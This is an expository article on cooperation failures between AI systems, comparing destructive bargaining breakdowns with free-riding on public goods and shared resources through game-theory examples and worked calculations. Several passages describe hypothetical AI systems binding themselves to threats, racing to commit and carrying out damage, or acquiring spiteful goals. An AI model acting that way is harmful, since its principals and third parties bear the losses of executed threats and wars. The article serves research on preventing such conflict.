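# Mutual destruction and undersupplied public goods as worst outcomes of conflict between AI systems

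## The two worst cases and the ideas needed to compare them

Cooperation failure between AI systems, a topic on the border of game theory and AI safety, is about how systems acting for different people, companies or states can leave all of those parties worse off than necessary. Researchers who worry about extreme cases tend to picture one of two outcomes. In one, the systems fail to strike a deal and destroy value in the fight that follows. In the other, the systems don't fight, but each draws on a shared resource or leaves others to contribute until the benefit they all wanted is gone.

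Suppose a port and an electricity supplier have each handed their contract talks to an AI system. Each system has threatened to punish a refusal of its terms. The port's system will turn away the supplier's fuel ships, and the supplier's system will cut the port's power. Both threats are binding, because a threat that a system could withdraw would put little pressure on the other side. Neither system gives way, so both carry out their threats. The ships wait offshore, the cranes stop, and each principal (the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts) loses far more than it would have lost by accepting the other's terms.

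Suppose six farming companies pump water from one aquifer, each through its own AI system. A company that pumps an extra tonne keeps everything it earns from that water, while all six bear the fall in the water table. Each system therefore pumps somewhat more than its share of what the rain replaces every season, and after some years the wells run dry. This happens without anyone making a threat or any talks breaking down, and there may have been no talks at all.

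An experiment on cooperation between AI agents might resemble either story, or neither. Telling which takes a small vocabulary.

Both stories take place in a mixed-motive setting, an interaction in which the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The economist Schelling introduced the term in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) to describe the relation between the two sides in a war, a strike or a negotiation, because neither "partner" nor "opponent" was the right word for them. Both stories also end in a Pareto-inefficient outcome, meaning that all parties would prefer some other available outcome. The outcomes at which no party can gain unless another loses make up the Pareto frontier. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each party, such that no party can do better by changing only its own. An equilibrium need not lie on the frontier, and this causes much of the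 trouble with shared resources.

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party is tempted to act selfishly, though all do better if all cooperate. For two players, it can be defined exactly using four payoffs: R when both cooperate, P when both defect, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating with a defector. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) count a game as a social dilemma when R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and the players have at least one reason to defect. That reason can be greed, when exploiting a cooperator gives a higher payoff than mutual cooperation (T > R), or fear, when mutual defection gives a higher payoff than being exploited (P > S).

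Social dilemmas among more than two parties often involve a public good or a common-pool resource. A public good, such as a flood wall, benefits everyone, whether or not they contributed to it. A common-pool resource, such as an aquifer, is a shared stock that anyone can draw on and that shrinks with use. Free-riding means benefiting from others' contributions or restraint without offering one's own.

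A bargaining problem is a situation with several efficient agreements that the parties rank differently. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a game with multiple Pareto-optimal equilibria over which the principals have conflicting preferences. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) gives the more traditional definition, which consists of a set of possible agreements and a "disagreement point", the payoffs if the parties reach none of them. Bargaining breakdown means that the parties reach no agreement even though some agreement would be better for all of them. The harm depends on the disagreement point. Two traders who walk away lose a trade, whereas the port and the supplier were left with an idle port and undelivered fuel.

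### Three games and their worst cells

Three small games show different ways parties can reach a bad outcome. Each table lists the row player's payoff first. The payoffs for the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken come from *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda on preventing conflict between very powerful AI systems.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
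|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Defect | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

A player scores one point more by defecting, whatever the other does. Against a cooperator, defecting gives 0 instead of −1, and against a defector, −2 instead of −3. So both defect and get −2 each. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, and it is also the worst outcome for the pair, with a total of −4 compared with −2 for mutual cooperation. The players reach it without miscalculating or misjudging each other. The farming companies are in the same position, with six players instead of two.

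| Chicken | Cooperate (swerve) | Defect (drive on) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate (swerve) | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Defect (drive on) | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In Chicken, two drivers head for each other, and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who is sure that the other will keep going does better to swerve, because swerving gives −1 and crashing gives −10. The crash is therefore not an equilibrium. In the two stable cells exactly one driver swerves, and each driver prefers the cell in which the other does. A crash can happen when each insists on the outcome it prefers, or when both randomise. With these numbers, the equilibrium in which both randomise has each player driving on one time in ten, so they crash in one play out of a hundred. Commitment makes matters worse. As Clifton notes, each driver has reason to throw the steering wheel out of the window, in plain sight, before the other does.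 If both do it at once, both are certain to get −10. The port and the supplier were harmed in this way, and it is the simplest model of an executed threat, which is harm that a party carries out because the target did not give in.

| Bach or Stravinsky | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Bach | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Two friends want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other prefers Stravinsky. The worst outcomes are the two mismatches, where each goes alone and gets nothing. In this version, which Stastny and colleagues use, the obvious solution is to toss a coin that both can see, for an expected payoff of 2.5 each. Stastny and colleagues then change the payoffs to 4, 1 for Bach and 2, 2 for Stravinsky, which leaves no obvious solution. Bach gives the larger total (5 against 4), while Stravinsky is better for the worse-off player (2 against 1).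 Another reasonable standard, the product of the two expected payoffs, favours a coin toss (3 × 1.5 = 4.5, against 4 for either concert). Two companies could each train a system on a defensible idea of fairness, and the systems could still choose different concerts. Neither side gains from a mismatch, so neither is tempted to defect, and the game is not a social dilemma.

Chicken is harder to file. It has the greed of a social dilemma and the rival equilibria of a bargaining problem, which probably helps to explain why the two pictures run together so easily. (Strictly, Clifton's numbers just miss the third condition for a social dilemma, because 2R and T + S both come to 0. The Chicken table that Leibo and colleagues print, with 3 each for mutual cooperation and 4 and 1 where one player yields, meets it.)

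Those two versions of Chicken rank the outcomes in the same order but differ in how bad they make the crash. Leibo and colleagues put it at 0, which is 3 points below mutual cooperation and only 1 point below yielding. Clifton puts it 10 points below mutual cooperation, in a table whose other payoffs all lie within 2 points of each other. Neither figure is a measurement. A Prisoner's Dilemma could be made worse in the same way, with payoffs of −1,000 for mutual defection and −1,001 for the exploited player, and it would still be a Prisoner's Dilemma. A reader can therefore learn from a game's name how the players can reach the bad outcome, but not how bad that outcome is.

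### Where the two pictures come from

The best-known image of free-riding comes from *Tragedy of Freedom in a Commons*, an excerpt from a 1968 article by the ecologist Hardin. On a pasture open to all, a herdsman who adds one animal keeps all the proceeds, a gain of nearly +1. All the herdsmen share the effects of the overgrazing it causes, so his own loss is only a fraction of −1. Every herdsman therefore gains by adding another animal, and then another, and Hardin calls the result ruin.

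The economist Olson (1965) had made a related argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* about groups such as trade unions and lobbies. Rational, self-interested members of a large group will not act for their common interest unless someone coerces them or rewards each of them separately, even if they all agree on the aim and the method. Small groups manage some voluntary effort, though usually less than would be best for the group. Ostrom records that the argument soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes the argument's structure as a Prisoner's Dilemma with many players.

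Writers usually cite Hardin and Olson together, but the two describe different losses. Olson's group fails to get something it never had, while Hardin's herdsmen destroy a pasture that was feeding them. This difference matters for judging how bad a free-riding failure can be.

The view of conflict as a breakdown in bargaining goes back to Schelling, who held that most conflicts are essentially bargaining situations. Even enemies share an interest in avoiding mutual damage, and only a war of complete extermination would be pure conflict. On this view, a labor strike may succeed without taking place, if the threat alone wins concessions. Both sides lose something by fighting a war, so both would have been better off reaching the same final settlement without it. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational leaders fail to do so, a question Powell (2006) calls the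 inefficiency puzzle of war. Fearon's main answers are private information that each side has reason to misrepresent, and promises that one side would later have reason to break.

The two lines of thought have always been closely related. In a 1971 preface, Olson thanks Schelling as the most helpful of his book's critics. But they locate the failure differently. In Olson's account, the members of a group can agree on everything and still not act, whereas in Fearon's, leaders miss a bargain that both would have accepted.

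### One name for both

Texts that shaped the study of conflict between AI systems place mutual destruction and undersupplied public goods in a single class. Clifton calls this class "cooperation failures" and defines it broadly as potentially catastrophic inefficiencies in interactions between actors who have very powerful AI. It includes destructive conflict, coercion, and social dilemmas that destroy value over long periods. Clifton writes that many of these failures can be understood as mutual defection in a social dilemma, and that losses from inefficient bargaining may grow massively with the actors' capabilities.

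Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, go further and use "conflict" for every Pareto-inefficient result of a mixed-motive interaction. On this definition, wars, lawsuits and the exhaustion of a shared natural resource are all conflicts. Their examples range from AI systems that advise military commanders to an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. They acknowledge in a footnote that others use the word more narrowly, but they chose the broad definition to distinguish these cases from "miscoordination", where agents with the same goal fail to work together.

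Grouping these cases makes sense because in all of them the parties miss out on joint gains when their interests differ, and some remedies, such as credible commitments, might help with several of them. But the broad definition covers only whether an outcome falls short of the frontier, not by how much, so it applies to a wasted restaurant table as well as a ruined country. It also doesn't distinguish parties that threatened each other from parties that merely acted in their own interest. If an experiment "reduced conflict" in this sense, the agents recovered some joint gain, but a reader would still need to ask how much and how the agents had been losing it.

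Many of the experiments use deep multi-agent reinforcement learning (deep MARL), which trains several neural-network agents together by trial and error. At each step, an agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called the reward. It then adjusts its network to collect more reward in future. Because the other agents are learning too, each agent's environment keeps changing. One run of the environment is an episode, and the total reward an agent collects in an episode is its return. The main score reported is usually the average return over episodes, and often over agents as well.

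Leibo and colleagues built Gathering, a game in which two agents earn 1 point for each apple they collect over an episode of 1,000 steps. Each agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the rival for a while, which leaves more apples for the shooter. Agents trained where apples were scarce fired more. When the researchers matched aggressive agents against peaceful ones, they found the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, even though the behavior looks like fighting. Apples only add points, so no agent's return can fall below zero.

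Recent work still treats the small games as one family. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) presents the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the Stag Hunt (in which two hunters do best together, but each can play safe by hunting alone) as social dilemmas, and has agents accumulate reward over repeated rounds of each.

An average score can hide a rare failure, as Clifton's numbers show. Agents that always defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma average −2 a round when they could have averaged −1, and anyone reading the results would notice. Agents that play Chicken at its randomising equilibrium average −0.1 when they could have averaged 0. That looks close to perfect, but they crash in one round in a hundred. Whether this is worrying depends on what the crash payoff of −10 represents, so a reader of any such experiment needs to know which failures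 can be catastrophic and which the reported score would reveal.

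## Recognising destruction that comes from failed bargaining

A costly war between capable parties is puzzling because both would have done better to agree on the same result without fighting. Fearon therefore argues that anyone explaining such a war must identify what kept the two sides from settling, and not just show that a leader expected to profit from it.

Suppose two AI systems, A and B, dispute a prize worth 100. Each would win a war half the time, the winner would take everything, and the war would cost each side 10. War is then worth 50 − 10 = 40 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each side more than 40. A's share can be anything between 40 and 60, a bargaining range whose width of 20 equals the two sides' combined war costs. Fearon proves that such a range exists whenever war is costly, neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and the parties can divide the prize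 finely enough. A costlier war widens the range, so on this reasoning the most destructive wars ought to be the easiest to avoid.

Some prizes, such as a throne, cannot be divided. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that a bargain exists even then. The parties can draw lots with the same odds as a war, which is worth 50 to each instead of the 40 they would expect from fighting. But the loser may refuse to hand over the prize and fight after all.

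Clifton's 2021 overview of research at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works to prevent extreme suffering caused by advanced AI, lists five things that can keep intelligent agents from reaching a settlement. They are private information, the inability to commit to a deal, incompatible commitments, false detection of defection, and a wish to harm (or no interest in agreement). Several can contribute to the same conflict, but they leave different evidence, and a remedy for one may not address another.

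### Private information and reasons to misstate it

Suppose now that B's war cost is either 10 (a tough B) or 40 (a weak B), and only B knows which. A's war cost is still 10. A makes a single offer, which B accepts if it is at least as good as war. Otherwise, B goes to war. War is worth 40 to a tough B and 10 to a weak B.

| A offers B | If B is weak | If B is tough |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Peace: A gets 60, B gets 40 | Peace: A gets 60, B gets 40 |
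| 10 | Peace: A gets 90, B gets 10 | War: A gets 40, B gets 40 |

Offering 40 always secures peace and leaves A 60. Offering 10 leaves A 90 if B is weak, but leads to war if B is tough, which leaves A 40. If w is the probability that B is weak, the low offer gives A an average of 90w + 40(1 − w), which exceeds 60 when w is above 0.4. At w = 0.8 the low offer averages 80, so A takes the risk, and war occurs in 20% of cases. The two sides together receive 100 in peace and 80 in war, so their joint payoff still averages 96, which makes the wars easy to miss, like the rare crashes in Chicken.

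A makes no mistake in risking war, because the gamble gives it a higher average payoff than certain peace. The result also holds with more than two kinds of B. Suppose B's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40. If A demands 50 + k, B fights whenever its cost is below k, which happens with probability k/40. A's average payoff is 50 + 0.75k − k²/40, which is highest at k = 15. So A demands 65, and B fights in 37.5% of cases. Fearon proves more generally that A's best demand carries some risk of war unless A's own war cost is high enough. With these numbers, A's cost would have to reach 40 before it settled for the safe demand of 50.

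A can't learn how much B would lose in a war just by asking, because a weak B that passes for tough gets 40 instead of 10, so it would claim to be tough. In Fearon's model, talk that carries no penalty changes neither the demand nor the risk of war, at least as long as A doesn't choose its demand at random. A claim becomes informative when making it requires a sacrifice that a weak party wouldn't want to make. In practice that often means mobilising troops or staking a leader's reputation, which can itself bring war closer. In the example with two kinds of B, even this kind of signal wouldn't help, because a tough B gets 40 whether it convinces A or fights, and so has no reason to make the sacrifice.

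The crisis of July 1914 followed this pattern. Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador on 21 July that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but German leaders knew that Russia had reason to exaggerate. Germany's secretary of state had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" three days earlier.

Private information can also lead both sides to expect victory. Before the war of 1904, as Fearon recounts, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Such optimism can eliminate the bargaining range. If A and B were each certain of winning, each would value war at 90, and no split of 100 could satisfy both. Japan had better intelligence about both armies, but it could not use this to get a better deal. The Russians would have had no reason to believe an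 announcement, and Japan would have lost part of its advantage by explaining how it planned to win.

When secrecy causes a war, a party that was unsure which opponent it faced has made a demand that a weaker opponent would have accepted. An experimenter can check for this by showing A what war would really cost B and running the dispute again. A should then offer 40 to a tough B and 10 to a weak one, and the wars should stop. Poor reasoning can look similar from outside, but if two systems have the same information and still disagree about who would win, secrecy isn't the explanation. Fearon suspects that limited reasoning may account for more human disagreements about military strength than secrets do. He knew of no clear case in which leaders had taken a rival's firmness in a crisis as evidence that their own side was less likely to win.

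### Deals that one side would later break

Private information is a poor explanation for a long war. After a few years of fighting, each side usually has a good idea of what the other can do and how much it will bear. Yet of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten, according to figures Powell takes from later work by Fearon. Powell also points to 1939, when better information made war more likely because Britain became more willing to fight as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted.

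Two well-informed parties may fail to settle because one of them would later have reason to break the deal. Suppose A and B are competing for a prize worth 100 a year for ten years. Each side loses 10 if they fight, and the winner takes everything that remains of the prize. Each has a 50% chance of winning this year, but from next year A's chance will be 70%. If B attacks now, it can expect 0.5 × 1,000 − 10 = 490. To prevent the attack, A can give B all of this year's 100 and promise it a share of the remaining 900. But next year A could expect 0.7 × 900 − 10 = 620 from fighting, so B cannot believe any promise that leaves A with less than that. B can therefore count on at most 280 from the later years, or 380 in total, so it attacks. Each side can then expect 490, although an even split would have given each 500.

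Powell derives a general condition from cases like this one. Bargaining breaks down when the amount the stronger party can secure by force rises by more than the surplus that peace would save. In the example, A's war value rises by 130, from 490 to 620, while peace would save only 20. Fearon stresses that the declining side goes to war to avoid the peace it would have to accept once its rival has grown stronger, so B can have reason to fight even if it does not expect A to attack next year.

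Concessions can cause the same problem when they make the other side stronger. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands that Stalin seems to have considered necessary for the defence of Leningrad, and the Winter War followed. Fearon writes that one of the main reasons for the refusal was that the Finns did not trust Stalin and feared he would use the islands to press for more.

An advantage to striking first has a similar effect, but an immediate one. If whoever attacks first wins 70% of the time, each side can expect 70 − 10 = 60 from a surprise attack, and no division of 100 can give both sides that much. Both would still prefer 50 each to a war, but neither can trust the other not to attack first. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on states racing to build artificial superintelligence, applies this reasoning to the period before one of them succeeds. It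 argues that the risk of pre-emptive war is significant and comes more from commitment problems than from private information.

*The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev, 2007) points out that this account does not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. The ten-year example obscures this gap because it assumes that a single war settles everything. The paper models war as a series of battles, with opportunities to negotiate throughout. An observer should therefore ask what the fighting changed, for instance whether it destroyed the source of the rising side's strength.

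When conflict results from an inability to commit, the parties may agree on the facts, the odds and even the deal they would both like, but the side that expects to lose power attacks before that happens. More information about each other will not stop them, but an enforcer they both trust would, and a slower shift in power might. Fearon notes that a rising state can even gain by giving away some of its new strength. He sees an example in the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let its rivals make matching gains.

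### Threats and colliding commitments

A compellent threat is a threat to harm a target unless it does something, such as pay or withdraw. (A deterrent threat is meant to stop the target from doing something.) Suppose A demands 30 from B and threatens damage that would leave B worse off by 50 and A by 5. B loses less by paying. But once B has refused, A would gain nothing by doing the damage, would lose 5, and might face retaliation. Both would be better off if A did not carry out the threat, so an executed threat is inefficient in the same way as a war.

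If B understands this, it can call A's bluff. A therefore has reason to bind itself, perhaps by handing the decision to a program that will do the damage automatically if B refuses. B has reason to bind itself never to pay, because nobody profits from threatening a target that cannot give in. If B learns of A's commitment before making its own, B pays. If A learns of B's commitment first, A makes no threat. But if both bind themselves before learning what the other did, the program does the damage, and A loses 5 and B loses 50. When each side has threatened the other, as the port and the electricity supplier did, both threats are carried out.

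Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that this could happen between advanced AI systems. The argument concerns agents that choose only by expected consequences and give no weight to how a situation arose. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will itself give in to a credible threat unless it worries about its reputation. Each agent wants to commit before the others do, which means committing before it has had much time to think. An agent is "first" if the others learn of its commitment before they make their own, regardless of clock time.

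Two sides can make incompatible commitments even when neither means to exploit the other. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each bind themselves to punish bullies heavily but define bullying slightly differently. One objects to any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other objects to any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When they meet many years later, these commitments lock them into all-out war. In a simpler case, from a research agenda that the Center on Long-Term Risk published in April 2026, two systems each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. Because verification takes time, each discovers too late that the other has done the same.

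When destruction comes from incompatible commitments, the parties' demands add up to more than is available, and each party made its demand before knowing the other's. The parties may have judged each other's strength correctly, and neither backs down once everything is known. An experimenter can test for this by rerunning the dispute with one side committing only after it has seen the other's commitment. That side should now give way. When destruction comes from an executed threat, the harm begins after the target has refused, when it can no longer change the target's answer. This sign should be interpreted cautiously, because an agent that expects to face other targets may do the damage to build a reputation. Fearon mentions that people sometimes explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam this way.

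### False detection of defection

Parties can keep the peace by promising to punish whoever breaks it, but this works only if they see correctly who did what. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a warning of an American missile launch and correctly judged that it was false. Clifton uses the incident to illustrate how noisy observation could lead to conflict. If an automatic system had been bound to retaliate, Petrov's judgement would have made no difference.

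A policy of ending cooperation for good after a single recorded defection, which game theorists call a grim trigger, makes even a low error rate serious. If there is a 1% chance in each round that one side wrongly records a defection, cooperation survives 100 rounds only about 37% of the time. Kokotajlo thinks that AI systems could adopt a grim trigger far more easily than people can, because they would only have to change their code.

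When a conflict starts from a mistaken observation, the first punishment in the experiment's log will be a response to an offence that never happened. Identifying it requires a record of what each agent did and a record of what the other agent observed. After that first error, each side may be retaliating against real attacks, so the later rounds alone will look like ordinary mutual defection. The conflict should disappear when the same agents are run with accurate observations.

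### A wish to harm

Clifton thinks that private information, broken promises, incompatible commitments and false alarms can all lead to catastrophe between AI systems, even when each faithfully serves its principals. A system that wants to do harm is more likely to have acquired goals its makers did not intend.

Clifton draws on research on human evolution for some possible origins of a desire to harm others. An agent may come to value punishment for its own sake after punishing those who departed from the outcome it preferred. It may come to value harming others because doing so once showed that it would accept losses to win a dispute. Harming competitors can also improve an agent's relative position, and hostility to outsiders can benefit its own group. Training many AI agents in competition might create similar pressures, though this is a conjecture. Clifton leaves open how AI systems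 could come to want harm on a vast scale.

If one party is spiteful, there may be no bargain that both sides prefer to war. Suppose B expects to gain 50 from war but lose 90, so war is worth 50 − 90 = −40 to it. B would rather surrender the whole prize and keep 0. If A cares only about its own payoff, it will accept, since it gets 100 from surrender and 40 from war. Now suppose that A subtracts twice B's payoff from its own. Surrender is still worth 100 to A, but war is worth 40 + 80 = 120, so no offer will satisfy A if B has nothing else to give. If A's spite counts as a preference, the war is Pareto-efficient, and an observer who checks only whether every party would have preferred some other outcome will not flag it.

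If an agent accepts a loss to hurt another when it has made no demand, no third party is watching, and no later round remains in which it could benefit, this suggests that it wants to do harm rather than to win a better deal. Refusing a settlement that offers it more than war is weaker evidence, because an agent that has committed to a higher demand will also refuse.

### Would more capable systems settle?

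Clifton accepts that superintelligent agents will often manage to cooperate. The disagreement is about whether ability removes every cause of conflict or only some. One may think it removes them all, because conflict is so wasteful that very capable agents have every reason not to fight, and they should be better than governments at finding ways to avoid it.

Suppose that two systems could prove facts about themselves and bind themselves to any agreement, perhaps by letting each other inspect their code. Proof would resolve the crisis example. A tough B loses nothing by proving that its war cost is 10, and once tough systems do this, A can treat silence as a sign of weakness and make the right offer to each type. Binding agreements would resolve the ten-year dispute, because A could commit now to giving B half of the prize every year.

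Both abilities are hard to achieve, because a system would have to show that the code it reveals is the code it runs, and even a very capable reader may be unable to work out what a complex program will do. Disclosure can also weaken the party that discloses, as it would have weakened Japan in 1904, so competing developers might avoid it when it would be most useful.

Other causes would remain even if both abilities worked perfectly. Systems can lock in incompatible demands only if they can bind themselves, so a greater ability to commit may make this kind of conflict more likely. A system that wants to hurt another would have no reason to use these abilities to avoid doing so. Better monitoring would make false alarms rarer, but a single one could still trigger an automatic response.

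*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) shows how two agents can fail to agree even if each can read the other's code. Two AI assistants have to arrange a meeting in one of three slots. Slot 1 gives the first principal a payoff of 3 and the second a payoff of 1, slot 2 gives them 1 and 3, and slot 3 gives them 1 each. If the assistants choose different slots, both principals get 0. Each principal submits a program that can read the other program before it chooses. Suppose each principal expects the other to submit a program that insists on its own favourite slot except against a program that never yields. Each principal's best reply is then a program that never yields, so both submit one and the meeting does not take place.

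As a remedy, DiGiovanni and colleagues propose a program that can renegotiate. It works out what would happen if both sides followed their original instructions. If the result would be wasteful and both programs have the same improvement in mind, they carry out that improvement instead, which here could be slot 3. Under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each is willing to renegotiate at least far enough to secure the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. In the example, each gets 1, which is better than nothing, but the total is 2 when 4 was available. The proofs assume that programs can read each other exactly and that nobody expects to be punished for being willing to renegotiate.

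Agents might be able to keep their stubborn demands and still avoid the worst consequences, which is a real point in favour of the optimists. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a method for war in which the parties bargain as they otherwise would but accept the result of a simulated war if the talks fail. In a related proposal, an agent adopts a harmless extra goal for others to threaten. The center expects advanced systems to use such methods by default, but does not think this is overwhelmingly likely. Less capable systems, or the people in charge of them, might make crude commitments that rule the methods out before anyone has understood them. In its April 2026 agenda, the center reported what it called anecdotal evidence that the models of the time were mostly poor at reasoning about these methods, even with substantial background material.

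Kokotajlo's reply to the doubt about capable agents also depends on the timing of commitments. A system that rushes to commit does so before it has done the thinking that would have shown it the danger, however clever it later becomes. Brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today, but Kokotajlo argues that AI systems could bind themselves more easily and credibly, and that some would be harder to retaliate against. Kokotajlo does not claim that disaster is the default outcome, and is unsure how big the problem is.

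*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) makes the opposite case. It first argued that a superintelligence could escape the pressure by not simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author announced a potentially fatal flaw in that argument and fell back on the narrower claim that, if both sides race and their commitments overlap a little, the proposed method can still keep the overlap from escalating into disaster.

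Another reply is that a sensible agent would refuse to reward anyone for committing first. If everyone knows this, an unfair commitment gains nothing and agents have no reason to race to commit. But the agents must then agree, at least roughly, on what is unfair. Kokotajlo's two enemies of bullying both had such a policy, and they went to war because their standards of fairness differed. Greater intelligence does not obviously produce a shared standard, since both of theirs are defensible. Capability is therefore a good reason to expect fewer wars over hidden facts and unenforceable promises, but a weaker reason to expect compatible commitments.

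Clifton objects to leaving the problem to more capable successors because efforts to align AI systems with human aims may fail early, and then no trustworthy successor would ever be available to help. Even if the early systems are trustworthy, they will have to bargain with one another over how to design the next ones, and competition may leave them little time to do it well.

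## Recognising losses that come from free-riding

The six farming companies can run their aquifer dry without any of the causes of failed bargaining, so an experimenter who looks for incompatible demands or rejected offers may find none. The evidence of free-riding is what each agent contributed or took, and how that affected the others.

Free-riding can cause a provision failure, in which people contribute too little to a public good, or an appropriation failure, in which they take too much from a common-pool resource. The temptation to free-ride is nearly the same in both cases, but the resulting losses differ.

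### Contributing too little

The usual laboratory model of provision is the linear public goods game. Four players hold 10 tokens each, and each decides how many to put into a shared fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four, including those who gave nothing. If a player contributes c and the group contributes C in total, that player ends with

(10 − c) + 1.6 × C / 4.

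Each token in the fund therefore returns 0.4 to the player who gave it and 1.6 to the group. The game is a dilemma whenever the multiplier is greater than 1 but smaller than the number of players.

| Players who give all 10 | Each contributor ends with | Each free-rider ends with | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | – | 64 |
| 3 | 12 | 22 | 58 |
| 2 | 8 | 18 | 52 |
| 1 | 4 | 14 | 46 |
| 0 | – | 10 | 40 |

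A player gains 6 by keeping the 10 tokens instead of contributing them, whatever the others do. If all four keep their tokens, each ends with 10 when they could have had 16. The group's shortfall, meaning the best achievable joint outcome minus the actual one, is 24, but nobody has less than at the start. A lone contributor does end with only 4, though the other three together gain more than that player loses. Every token in the fund adds 0.6 to the group's total, so the group can't end with less than the 40 it began with.

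In an experiment, a provision failure shows up as low or declining contributions and payoffs that settle near the starting endowment. Human groups typically start out fairly generous and contribute less over time. The possible gain doesn't shrink, because each round starts with fresh tokens, so a group that starts cooperating in round 30 can still earn 64.

Low contributions can also mean that the agents haven't understood the game. Raising the multiplier from 1.6 to 5 would test this, because each token contributed would then return 1.25 tokens to the agent that gave it. Even a purely selfish agent should then contribute everything, so selfishness wouldn't explain why an agent still holds back.

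### Taking too much

A lake holds 100 fish. After each harvest, the remaining fish double in number, up to 100. Five users share the lake for twelve rounds.

| Catch per user each round | Total catch in twelve rounds | State of the lake |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 540 | Full |
| 10 | 600 | Full |
| 11 | 195 | Empty in round four |
| 20 | 100 | Empty in round one |

If the users take 10 fish each per round, they take 50 in total and leave 50, which double to 100 again. If they take 20 each, they get 100 fish once and leave none to reproduce. If they take 11 each, the lake holds 90 fish in the second round, 70 in the third and only 30 in the fourth, when the users take whatever is left. For the first three rounds, each of them gets 11 fish instead of 10, so in an experiment that ended there they would score higher than the group that preserved its lake.

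A single user can cause the same collapse. If four users take 10 fish each and the fifth takes 11, the lake is empty in round six, after a total catch of 293. This happens because the lake can replace at most 50 fish each round. If the users had taken 9 each, they would have given up a tenth of the catch, but one user's extra fish would have done no harm.

For each extra fish caught now, the group must catch two fewer next round to restore the lake. If the five users share that cut equally, the one who took the extra fish gives up only 0.4 of a fish next round, so the temptation resembles the one in the public goods game. The outcome differs because the users start with a lake that could have supplied 50 fish a round indefinitely. If they empty it, they lose both the future catch and the means of producing it, and later restraint can't help because no fish are left to reproduce. How serious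 this is depends on what else the users can live on.

Free-riding can run down a shared resource when the amount available in one round depends on what people left in the last one. Whether people "give" or "take" doesn't settle this. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) included some games in which all the tokens began in the shared fund and players could withdraw up to their own endowment. These games had the payoffs of an ordinary public goods game, even though players took from a shared fund as they would from a commons. A group that withdrew everything ended up with as many tokens as it started with. A public good can also be an existing stock. If nobody pays to maintain a flood wall, the town loses protection that it already had.

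At least at first, people seem to overuse a common pool more than game theory predicts, whereas in public goods games they usually cooperate more than it predicts. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom and colleagues gave eight participants tokens to invest in a common pool. The group would have earned most by investing 36 tokens in total, and game theory predicted 64. Participants in the basic version invested even more than 64. They could recover from a bad start because their pool did not shrink. In a lake where the remaining stock doubles, the same early overuse might have exhausted the stock before anyone learned to hold back.

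A record of the stock gives the earliest warning of an appropriation failure, because catches can stay high while the stock falls, then drop for everyone, including users who held back. The experimenter should also check that the agents could have sustained the resource. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), which studies language-model agents, does this by calculating what a single planner would have done. Another useful check is to give one agent the whole lake. If it empties the lake, it is planning badly rather than free-riding. If everyone knows that round twelve is the last, though, emptying the lake in that round is efficient and brings the best possible catch to 650. The same questions apply to the commons in which Pérolat and colleagues (2017) trained learning agents, and to GovSim, a simulation in which groups of language-model agents share a renewable resource.

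### When falling short loses everything

In the linear game every token helps a little, but a threshold good benefits people only if contributions reach a target. For example, a flood wall that is half a metre too low may be no better than no wall.

Milinski and colleagues (2008) tested this in an experiment they called a collective-risk dilemma. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which reran part of the experiment, describes the design. Each player in a group of six received €40 and put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had not contributed, and the €120 paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it fell short, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing their remaining money, depending on the condition. Most groups missed the target. Even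 when the risk was 90%, only about half reached it.

The three conditions are not equally good evidence of free-riding, because the players did not always have money to gain by succeeding.

| Risk if the group falls short | Each gives €20 and keeps | Nobody gives; each keeps on average |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 |

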